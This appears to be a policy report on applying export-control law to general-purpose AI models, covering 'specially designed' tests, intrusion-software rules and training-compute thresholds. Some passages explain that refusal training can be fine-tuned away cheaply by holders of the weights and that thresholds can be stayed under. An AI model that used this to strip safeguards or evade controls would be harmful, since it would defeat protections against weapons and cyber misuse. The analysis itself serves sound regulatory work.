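# Using export control doctrine to assess how easily general-purpose AI models can be turned to harm

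## What do export controls control, and why are AI models a hard case?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from states and groups they distrust. Many of these controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses. For example, a pump, a laser or a bacterial culture may serve a factory or a hospital in one country and a weapons programme in another. Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software and answer scientific questions pose a similar problem, and governments have started to apply export controls to them.

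A licence requirement is less strict than a ban. The exporter tells a government agency what the item is, who is buying it and for what use, and the agency approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. In the United States, the agency is usually the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to BIS's *General Information* on the rules, only a relatively small percentage of exports require a licence application. Many items are not on a control list, others need a licence for only a few countries, and exceptions cover many of the rest.

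Export controls cover more than shipping goods. Under US law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an engineer in Ohio who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague has exported it. Sending non-public data to a recipient abroad also counts as an export. AI models are transferred almost entirely in these ways, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that such transfers are much harder for authorities to detect than shipments of physical goods. To prove a violation, authorities need specialised audits and digital forensics.

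### The main regimes

Four informal groups of governments agree on what to control. Each member then writes the agreed lists into its own law and decides which licences to grant. Two bodies of binding law, one American and one European, matter most for AI.

- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies.
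- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 governments, covers nuclear material and equipment, and dual-use items that could contribute to a nuclear explosive.
- The Australia Group covers 89 precursors of chemical weapons, along with pathogens and production equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* dates it to 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran.
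- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven countries formed in 1987 and 35 now belong to, concentrates on rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km.
- The EAR put the agreed lists into US law and add controls of America's own.
- Regulation (EU) 2021/821 does similar work for the European Union. As EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises it, an annex lists the items that need authorisation, and further rules cover unlisted items meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

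A control list is a published list of items that need a licence because of their technical properties. The American one is the Commerce Control List. An item that falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but fits no entry on the list is classified as EAR99, and exporters can usually ship it without a licence.

### Three questions about a machine tool

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* directs exporters to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Leaving the destination aside, assessing the item and its buyer means answering three questions: what can the item do, what was it designed for, and who will use it for what?

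Export controls set exact capability limits for computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal into products such as engine parts or hip implants. Applying these limits requires no knowledge of the customer. Entry 2B001 of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online text, covers a milling machine with five or more axes that can move in coordination if its "unidirectional positioning repeatability" is 0.9 micrometres or better along an axis shorter than one metre. Repeatability means how closely the tool returns to the same point when it approaches from the same side, and 0.9 micrometres is roughly a hundredth of the width of a human hair. For axes of four metres or more, the limit loosens to 6 micrometres. The builder measures five machines by an international standard and averages the results for each axis. A builder whose model falls just outside the limit should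 reaffirm its accuracy every eighteen months.

Design matters in the same entry's exceptions, which cover special-purpose machines limited to making dental prostheses or faceted jewellery, and lathes "specially designed" for contact lenses. (Specially designed is the legal test of whether an item was developed to have the properties that make it controlled.) A neighbouring entry, 2B003, uses the phrase to control machines rather than exempt them, and applies to those specially designed for finishing large hardened gears. The contact-lens exception has a further condition that is relevant to AI. Besides being designed for lenses, the lathe must have a controller that accepts only ophthalmic software for its part programs, and it must not have a vacuum chuck, a device that holds the workpiece by suction. The drafters presumably added these limits because a lens lathe without them could soon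 be used to cut other things.

A machine that meets none of the thresholds may still make missile parts, so the third question is what the item will ultimately be used for and by whom, known as its end use and end user. According to *War Machine* (2024), an investigation by the Washington research group C4ADS, Russia's defence industry makes precision-guided munitions and aircraft parts with foreign computer-controlled machine tools, which it historically bought from countries whose governments now support Ukraine. Regulators cannot tell from a machine's specifications whether its buyer makes munitions or tractor gearboxes. Governments therefore add catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended end use or end user. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, traces the American clauses to the early 1990s and says they target widely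 available goods that could still help a weapons programme.

At about the same time, a gap in the nuclear export control list came to light. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought dual-use goods that the group's guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover. The group responded in 1992 with a second set of guidelines for dual-use items. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation names machine tools and lasers among the goods it covers. The important fact in that case was what the buyer could build from the goods, and inspecting each item at the border would not have revealed it.

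### What an AI model consists of

The models at issue are mostly large language models and their relatives, each of which consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that runs them. The weights set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training begins with weights that produce nonsense. The developer's computers feed in text, compare the network's prediction of each next word with the actual word, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process a huge number of times. SIPRI describes the resulting weights as essentially the model's "knowledge". Producing them may take a data centre and months of work, but they can be copied as quickly as any other large file.

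Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, usually for a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise its patient records. Developers also use fine-tuning to make their models safer. In refusal training, they pair dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, with replies that decline, and adjust the weights until the model usually declines. This changes what the model tends to output but does not reliably remove the chemistry it learned earlier, and a person who has the weights can often fine-tune the refusals away.

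It therefore matters a great deal who holds the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Once developers publish weights, they lose control of them, as Khawam observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can screen requests, keep logs, alter the model or close an account. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but on the provider's machines and terms. It is legally disputed whether these customers have received an export at all. The question has mattered in practice since June 2026, when a US directive put two hosted models under a licence requirement.

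### Where the three questions run into trouble

On paper, existing export controls already cover AI models. SIPRI explains that a model may count as "software" or "technology", and that catch-all clauses apply if it is destined for a weapons programme. The controls are easy to apply in some cases, because many arms producers collect and label their own training data or commission a data set. If a model was trained on thousands of labelled images of tanks, that is good evidence of what its makers wanted it to do. The controls are harder to apply to general-purpose models.

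A general-purpose AI model has no single design purpose. Its developer trained it on a broad sample of human writing so that it would be useful for tasks nobody had listed in advance. Applying a test based on the purpose behind an item's properties would therefore turn up hundreds of purposes, nearly all of them innocent. A government can't simply control the whole class either. SIPRI's assessment is that covering every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and commercial trade.

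Harmful and harmless abilities also overlap. A model that can find a software flaw for an engineer to repair can find the same flaw for an intruder, and much of the knowledge behind a vaccine is about how a pathogen works. The drafters of the milling machine entry could use a measurable property, repeatability, and set the limit so that less exact machines fall outside it. Nobody has found a property of language models that separates dangerous uses from ordinary ones as neatly. The United States did try a technical threshold in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which among other things required licences for the weights of the most heavily trained unpublished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule and announced its withdrawal that May. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026),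 a regulation mainly about chips and data centres.

The third difficulty is that the buyer can change the item cheaply after delivery. A licensing officer judges an item as it stands at the time of export. That is reasonable for a machine tool, because making a mediocre mill accurate to under a micrometre would mean rebuilding much of it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, however, can alter its behaviour by training it on a modest set of examples with rented computers. They can also extend what it does without changing the weights, by connecting it to a search engine, a laboratory database or a program that lets it work through long tasks unattended. An assessment made at release may therefore be out of date for some users within a week.

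Control lists take some account of later changes. Entry 2B001 covers machine tools that "can be equipped" with electronic numerical control, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by shipping the controller separately. But the entry refers to the manufacturer's technical specifications, so it counts only upgrades the manufacturer has documented. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of everything other people might turn the model into.

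### Adaptability

These tests handle adaptability badly. This report uses the term to mean how much harmful capability an actor can get from a model by modifying it or building on it, and how much money, skill, data and time that takes. Adaptability is better described by a curve than by a single score. The horizontal axis shows the resources an actor puts in, and the height of the curve shows the most harmful capability the actor can get with them. One model may yield nothing dangerous until a team of virologists has spent a year on it with data that few people have, while another may yield something dangerous after a weekend's work and a few hundred dollars.

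A model's present capability, meaning what it does as delivered, does not show how easily someone could modify it to do more. Suppose that two models both fail to help with a pathogen question. The first model's developer left virology papers out of the training data, while the second's included them and relied on refusal training. A person with the weights and some skill at fine-tuning would probably get much further with the second model, because they would only need to remove its refusals rather than teach it virology.

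The form of release can change how easily a model can be turned to harm, even when its present capability stays the same. If a company offers the same weights as a download and through its own servers, the two versions may answer every question identically on the first day. Downloaders can then retrain their copy in any way they can afford. Customers of the hosted version can build on its answers and connect it to other software, but they can retrain it only as far as the company permits, and the company can withdraw it. A single rating for both versions would hide this difference.

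Adaptability is also separate from the user's intent. A vaccine laboratory and a would-be poisoner with equal budgets and skill face the same curve when they download the same file. Their intent affects only whether they try to adapt it. But adaptability and intent interact in determining the total risk. If adapting a model for harm takes a lot of time and money, few of the people who want to do harm can manage it, and investigators have time to notice those who try. If it is quick and cheap, people with little money or training can do it too, and an exporter who has never met them has little chance of learning what they intend.

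## How do control lists separate what an item can do from what it was designed for?

Many entries on the Commerce Control List apply only to items "specially designed" for some function. Since October 2013, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have defined this phrase through a series of steps, and the early steps concern the item's properties and what it works with. The designer's purpose, which is what the phrase literally refers to, becomes relevant later as one possible ground for releasing an item from control, and the exporter has to prove it with documents.

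### Catch and release

Officials call the structure of the definition, which is in section 772.1 of the EAR, "catch and release". Paragraph (a) catches an item in either of two ways:

- Under (a)(1), the item has, as a result of its development, properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions in a list entry.
- Under (a)(2), the item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with something on the list.

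Paragraph (b) then excludes some of the items that paragraph (a) covers, but only parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. For a complete product such as a machine tool, (a)(1) is the only test, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). Its maker therefore cannot exempt it by showing that its purpose was harmless.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrates (a)(1) with a garage door opener. One list entry covers devices for setting off explosives electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that makes another machine act, and a bomber could connect that machine to a charge. BIS still does not treat the opener as specially designed, because it works only at short range and its encoding is less advanced than firing equipment usually needs. A device with a longer range, interference-resistant encoding and signals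 specific to blasting caps would qualify, because those properties have a "direct and proximate" link to the controlled function that is "central or special". BIS compares the devices almost entirely on performance. The law firm Steptoe calls the wording highly vague. Applying it often takes detailed knowledge of related products, and the answer may change as the market and technical standards change.

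An item needs to meet only one of the six releases in paragraph (b). In the table, "lightly controlled" means the list controls a product only for anti-terrorism reasons.

| Release | What frees the item | What the exporter relies on |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | The government has already ruled that the item does not belong under a "specially designed" entry | The ruling |
| (b)(2) | It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar minor part | The kind of part it is |
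| (b)(3) | It matches a part used in an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product that is in production | Function, performance, form, fit and current use |
| (b)(4) | Its developer knew it would be for controlled products and also for uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones | Documents from development |
| (b)(5) | Its developer made it for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in view | Documents from development |
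| (b)(6) | Its developer knew it would be for uncontrolled products, alone or together with lightly controlled ones | Documents from development |

A component's original purpose is irrelevant under (b)(3). One that engineers developed for a fighter aircraft can stop being controlled once a manufacturer is building the same component into ordinary pick-up trucks. Changes to the component can matter, however. In BIS's example, a fuel pump from a civil aircraft still counts as equivalent to the original if engineers reshape it only to fit a military aircraft, but not if they also build it from stronger materials so that it can pump at higher pressure.

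The last three releases, by contrast, depend only on what the developer knew during development, not on later sales or market share. To use these releases, the exporter must have documents from that time, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts, however innocent the item's history. The releases therefore test recorded intent, so the outcome depends partly on how well a company keeps its files.

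### "Required" technology

In export law, "technology" means information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, such as blueprints, formulae or manuals. The control list mostly covers only the technology "required" for a listed item, which means only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level, characteristic or function.

The EAR explain this with an imaginary product that needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or more. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach no more than 399 MHz. Adding D and E lets the manufacturer reach 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", even if nobody could make the product without A, B and C.

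In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a fuller definition of "peculiarly responsible" on the catch-and-release pattern. It would have covered anything used in developing or making an item under the EAR unless an exclusion applied. Twelve commenters objected that the definition was confusing and would greatly widen the controls. BIS agreed and dropped it, according to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), and relied on the 400 MHz example to illustrate the term. Under the same document, a civil aircraft switch adapted for a military aircraft is a new item. The know-how common to both switches keeps its civil classification, and only the additional or different know-how comes under the military entry.

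Intentions don't affect the result of this test, although the wording of a list entry can make purpose relevant. If an entry covers aircraft specially designed "for military use", any technology peculiar to making an aircraft military counts as "required", however minor it is.

### Three AI cases

Dual-use lists generally attach software and technology controls to each controlled item. For example, one entry might cover missile guidance sets of a certain accuracy, while related entries cover software specially designed for developing them and technology required for developing them. It matters whether officials class an AI model as software or technology, because the releases in paragraph (b) apply only to software.

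The garage door opener is of limited help as a precedent for a general-purpose language model classified as software. The opener escapes control because it performs too poorly for the job, not because people normally use it on garages. A model that makes serious errors in guidance design would escape control for the same reason, but a model that could do the work competently would be harder to exempt. Under the EAR, different products can share the properties that make an item specially designed, so bridge builders' use of the same mathematical skill does not settle whether the model is specially designed.

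The developer would probably turn to (b)(5), the release for general-purpose software. Its design documents and marketing plans would describe an assistant for all kinds of work, which would release the model from control whether or not it can design a guidance set. If the developer had signed a defence contract during development, it might lose (b)(5) but could still try (b)(4), which requires only that its records show uncontrolled uses as well. Recorded intent therefore does little to screen products from companies that sell to both military and civilian customers. All of this is uncertain, because the releases are worded for things that go "in or with" a product, and a model that helps to design a guidance set does not go in or with it in the ordinary sense.

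Now suppose that an arms company fine-tunes the same model on records of guidance tests, and the fine-tuned model can design a guidance set that the original could not. By analogy with the aircraft switch, the fine-tuned model is a new item, so the original's classification does not carry over. Its new ability results from development, which suggests that (a)(1) applies. Release (b)(5) would not apply, because the company's records show what it was training the model for. Nor would (b)(3), because the model's performance has changed, as the stronger fuel pump's did. The model might still be released under (b)(4), but only if there were documented plans for an uncontrolled product.

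If officials treated the model's weights as technology, the aircraft switch suggests that only the difference between the two models would count as "required". Some fine-tuning methods store their changes in a small separate file, which an exporter could classify on its own, but others adjust every weight and leave no separate part to classify.

The 400 MHz example also gives an odd result when applied to refusals. Suppose a model learned weapons chemistry in its original training but declines to discuss it, and a short round of fine-tuning removes the refusals. On a literal reading, the fine-tuning corresponds to technologies D and E because it brings the model to the controlled level. The original training, which supplied all the chemistry, corresponds to A, B and C. The test therefore picks out the last step to the controlled level, which for AI models may be the least expensive one.

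A curated training set is information, so it would most naturally count as technology. Suppose engineers have collected thousands of flight recordings, discarded the irrelevant ones and labelled the rest with the guidance error at each moment. If a model reaches the controlled level when trained with this set but not without it, the set is a strong candidate for "required". Evaluators could run that comparison, at least for fine-tuning, which takes little compute. A huge collection of ordinary web pages would rarely count as "required" for any particular weapon.

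### Design intent in the data

A data set can also be evidence of purpose. In SIPRI's 2026 paper, Kolja Brockmann suggests that exporters look for indicators at each stage of an AI system's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many applications that they would seldom count as required, even where the finished model is controlled. Raw data is also weak evidence of purpose. But developers then select, structure, label and augment the data, and these choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. The classifiers they add, which sort inputs into categories, shape the model further. An official who could inspect this work might learn more about the developer's aims than from a marketing plan, because a company building a targeting model can easily leave that aim out of its plan but needs data suited to targeting to train the model well.

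Brockmann makes an exception for algorithms that learn from large sets of unlabelled data. Developers do most of the original training of language models this way, so the indicators are weakest for a general-purpose model and become useful when someone fine-tunes it. The indicators also miss off-the-shelf models that developers built for many uses and that customers later put into military systems. Governments also differ in how strictly they read "specially designed or modified". Brockmann offers the indicators to supplement a traditional assessment of the export.

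Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, also want export controls to concentrate on training data. They argue that the software and hardware of AI systems are familiar, but what the systems learn is unique. But their main concern shows how data can create a military capability that nobody intended. Commercial models learn from personal information that companies have scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and the same information could help armed forces with surveillance and targeting. Since nobody chose the data for that purpose, a record of how the developer curated it would not reveal the risk.

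### Intrusion software

Governments have tried to control a kind of software by its function alone. In December 2013, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added items related to "intrusion software" to their dual-use list. The new clauses were meant to protect activists and dissidents from tools that companies were selling to governments for breaking into phones and computers. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues supported that aim but warned in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014) that the wording would harm security research and defensive software.

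The definition of intrusion software has two parts, and software must meet both. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. Second, it must extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the computer runs instructions from outside. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* explains that the states controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled the technology for developing it.

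Security researchers do many of the same things as intruders. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make a computer do something it should not. "Exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities," Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015). A convincing exploit often has to get past the computer's protections and redirect a program, and one that does both fits the definition whether its author plans to report the flaw to the manufacturer or sell the exploit to a secret police force.

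The negotiators apparently had not intended this. Experts involved in the talks told Just Security that the target was commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers use. Officials gave Privacy International a similar account of research tools. But the text on developing intrusion software, which exporters have to comply with, contained no exception for research.

The problem became urgent in May 2015, when BIS proposed putting the controls into US law. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published in the Federal Register, would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. It expressly covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points by attacking their own networks. BIS would by default refuse licences for items with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities".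 A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Because of the deemed export rule, an American researcher might have needed a licence to discuss unpublished work with a foreign colleague in the same office.

BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said the entries were too broad and, technically, failed to describe the items that governments wanted to control. Others objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business, or warned that the technology control could cripple research. Google (2015) argued that BIS could not fix the scope on its own and that the Wassenaar states would have to change the text.

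In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) traced the trouble to the attempt to define a technical capability independently of intent. He acknowledged that this would spare regulators from judging anyone's motives, but argued that it fails for software in general. According to Motherboard, Bratus and his co-authors had proposed defining surveillance software as software that secretly steals sensitive information from a target, rather than as software that breaks into a computer. That definition is closer to the harm, but whether a program is stealing depends partly on what the computer's owner has agreed to, which the code alone does not show.

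The US government gave up on its proposal and went back to the Wassenaar states in 2016 and 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the three main changes that they published in December 2017:

- The entries now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of the looser "operation" and "communication with".
- The technology controls no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Disclosure means working on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability".
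- The software control no longer applies to products that only deliver updates, provided that the updates run with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator and leave no intrusion software behind.

Only the change to "command and control" is based purely on function. The exclusion for disclosure and incident response depends on purpose, and the one for updates depends partly on consent.

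BIS went further in the same direction when it put the revised controls into US law in October 2021. It created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets exporters send the listed items to most destinations without applying for a licence. Its limits depend on the destination and the end user, and are looser for banks, insurers and hospitals. The exception is also unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with information or computer systems without the owner's authorisation. BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year. It revised the exception in May 2022 in response to comments.

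The software entry could already apply to some AI models. A company that fine-tunes a model to write exploits that get past a computer's protections has arguably made software specially designed for generating intrusion software. A general-purpose model that picked up the same ability while learning to program probably falls outside the entry, even if it writes better exploits. The fine-tuned model would not qualify for the vulnerability disclosure exclusion, because the exclusion covers technology, such as the details of a flaw, and not the tools. To export the model without a licence, the company would normally have to rely on the 2021 exception. It would then have to consider who the customer is and whose computers the customer means to test, because a thief may need the same exploit to attack a bank's systems as the bank needs to check them.

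## Can a performance threshold pick out dangerous models?

Numerical limits work fairly well for machine tools, whose accuracy directly affects what they can make. High-performance computers are a closer precedent for AI models because they too have many harmless uses, and their power grew quickly while governments were trying to control them.

### Speed limits for computers

In the 1990s, the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Officials calculated the rating from the machine's specifications rather than by timing it. They worried, among other things, that fast machines would help other states design nuclear weapons.

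From January 1996, computers sold to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan needed a licence if they exceeded 2,000 MTOPS for military customers or 7,000 MTOPS for civilian ones. President Clinton announced new limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS in July 1999 and raised them again more than once. In January 2001 he set a single limit of 85,000 MTOPS for both, and a year later President Bush raised it to 190,000, which was 95 times the 1996 limit for military customers. They raised the limits because manufacturers were about to sell ordinary business computers that exceeded the old ones, and licensing them all made little sense. A 2,000 MTOPS machine was still as useful for weapons work as it had been in 1996.

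Buyers could also get around the limits by linking smaller computers into a cluster. Fifty machines rated at 1,900 MTOPS would each have fallen below the strictest limit of 1996, but their combined rating would have been 95,000 MTOPS. A cluster runs slower than its combined rating when the machines have to exchange a lot of data, but many scientific calculations divide up well. In its December 2000 report *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, concluded that controls on individual machines could not stop a country from clustering uncontrolled ones, and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure.

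The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced MTOPS in April 2006 with "adjusted peak performance". To calculate it, an exporter takes each processor's maximum rate of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientists use. The exporter multiplies that rate by 0.9 for a vector processor, which handles whole rows of numbers at once, or by 0.3 for any other processor. The results are added up and expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. For example, a machine with 1,000 ordinary processors, each capable of 4 billion operations a second, rates 1.2 weighted teraflops, which was above the initial limit of 0.75.

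The new formula was more lenient towards machines built from mass-market processors, but buyers could still cluster computers that fell below the limit. Regulators also had to keep raising the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) amended the entry for computers again, effective March 2023. By then the limit was 70 weighted teraflops, more than ninety times the 2006 figure.

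### The entry for model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091, the only entry on the US control list written for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains why the entry covers weights. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, but training new weights may be much harder. A thief who copies the weights can also send them anywhere in the world immediately.

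The entry covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, trained with at least 10^26 operations. The threshold counts total operations, so a developer could not stay under it by training slowly. BIS had decided that this total, often called training compute, was a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The firm expected BIS to raise the threshold over time. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. If so, BIS was aiming at the next generation of models.

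Exporters would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the amending text in an online archive of AI policy documents. Officials would have refused by default if the recipient had its headquarters anywhere other than the United States or eighteen listed partners, such as Japan and Germany. Companies based in those places could have stored the weights in most other countries without a licence if the facility met strict security standards. Its operators would have had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operators would have had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined API.

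BIS left published weights out of the entry, in line with its general practice, and put no new restrictions on apps and APIs. Most people get models in one of these two ways, so the entry mainly concerned where companies stored their most valuable files. This is nearly the opposite of what a guide to ease of misuse should focus on, because anyone who downloads published weights can modify them as they like.

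A further exclusion tied the threshold to the most advanced model with published weights. A closed model was exempt from control if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as that model. For example, if matching the most advanced published model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence. The exclusion resembles foreign availability, the export control test of whether a comparable item can be obtained from sources outside the control.

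The law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes this exclusion as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one. But the exclusion's text compares numbers of training operations, and the number "needed" depends on whose training methods are assumed. If officials assumed ordinary methods, an unusually efficient developer's closed model could outperform every published model and still qualify for the exclusion.

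BIS also had to decide how to treat existing models that people train further. According to the National Law Review, a model built on published weights stayed outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The second figure is higher only if the most advanced open-weight model took more than 10^26 operations to train. King & Spalding knew of no open-weight model above that level in January 2025, so the fixed figure would have applied at first.

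The entry extended to models that developers trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US rules. It also expressly covered versions of controlled models changed by fine-tuning or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Approved overseas data centres could fine-tune a controlled model without further permission if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 per cent of the number of operations used in the original training.

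Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A May 2026 legal decision by the audit agency GAO, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), treated the rule as still legally in effect and found that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. BIS removed the entry, 4E091, along with other provisions on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulation that removed them instead controls chips for data centres serving companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. No licensing decisions exist to show whether the entry would have caught the right models.

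### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute with a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that make up the text a model processes. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token, which in many designs are only a fraction of the total. The 6 arises because predicting the next token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

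Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations (6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion), about an eleventh of the 10^26 threshold in 4E091. To reach the threshold, the developer would need about 333 trillion tokens with the same number of active parameters, or about 556 billion active parameters with the same number of tokens. A company could therefore build a large and capable model while staying far below the threshold.

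The allowance for further training was generous. It was fixed at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the compute used to train the whole model in the example. Someone could download that model, use more compute training it to write exploits than the original developer used to train it, and still need no licence under 4E091.

### What training compute misses

The count does not measure what a model learned. In justifying the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security officials gave the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons at low cost. Such a specialised model may need far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the entry could have failed to cover the danger they described. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had dealt with this by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained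 mainly on biological sequence data, 10^23 operations instead of 10^26.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a large model's answers, further weakens the link between compute and capability. The smaller model can gain abilities that would have taken far more computation to learn from ordinary text. If officials count only the smaller model's own training, they leave out the computation used to train the large one.

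Fine-tuning adds very little to the total computation used to train a model. Training the example model on another 10 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^18 operations, or one three-millionth of the original total. That may be enough to remove a model's refusals, which could matter more to someone seeking weapons advice than doubling the original training. A threshold low enough to cover such fine-tuning would also cover a hospital training a model to summarise patient records.

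The count also leaves out tools that users connect to a model and inference-time computation, which is the extra computation used when a model runs for longer on each problem. Generating one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 10^11 operations for the example model. A user who has it make a thousand attempts at an exploit, each 100,000 tokens long, uses 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the training compute. The user needs only one attempt to succeed, and a test program can pick out any that do. Clusters posed a similar problem for the old computer controls, because the buyer assembled the dangerous capability after the sale.

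Training compute is in one respect a worse measure than MTOPS was, because the capability it indicates changes over time. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could do much the same work in 2002 as in 1996, even if the limit had moved. But developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount of training computation, so a fixed threshold would let increasingly capable models pass beneath it. It would also catch more routine models as chips became cheaper. Raising the threshold would exempt the routine models, but it would also exempt more of the capable ones.

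### The case for counting anyway

A compute threshold has practical advantages over a test of dangerous abilities. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, because the budget for chips and electricity depends on that number. Evaluators can test a model's abilities only once it exists, and by then a thief may already have the weights. Testing also requires specialists, who may disagree about how much a model's advice would help someone trying to make a pathogen.

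An inspector could check the operation count from hardware records. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would train the example model in about 26 days. Reaching 10^26 operations would take the same chips more than nine months. If the company had rented them for only a month, an inspector would know that it had not reached the threshold on that cluster, without seeing the weights or asking the model about weapons. The expense also keeps the number of companies near the threshold small, which makes supervision easier.

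The exclusion for models no more advanced than published ones made 4E091 somewhat less simple. To use it, a developer had to estimate how many operations it would take to match the best open model on "widely used benchmarks" (standard tests of ability). The amending text in AGORA refers to an "aggregate" of these benchmarks in one provision and an "average" in another, and leaves the choice of tests and any weighting to technical notes elsewhere. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that a model fell outside the entry, but the answer could change whenever anyone published a better model. Any such change would have favoured the exporter, so a company that planned around the fixed figure of 10^26 would not have unexpectedly breached the rule.

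The threshold is most useful for deciding which new models to examine first. A company about to use 10^26 operations to train a model is probably building one of the most capable general-purpose models in the world, and regulators have good reason to arrange tests before the company sends the weights abroad. A low operation count is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A small model trained intensively on exploit code or pathogen data would also need testing, even if it fell far below the threshold.

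## How do catch-all clauses work?

Performance thresholds are of little use for items that nearly everyone uses harmlessly. Under a catch-all clause, whether a drum of solvent or an office computer needs a licence can depend on the customer.

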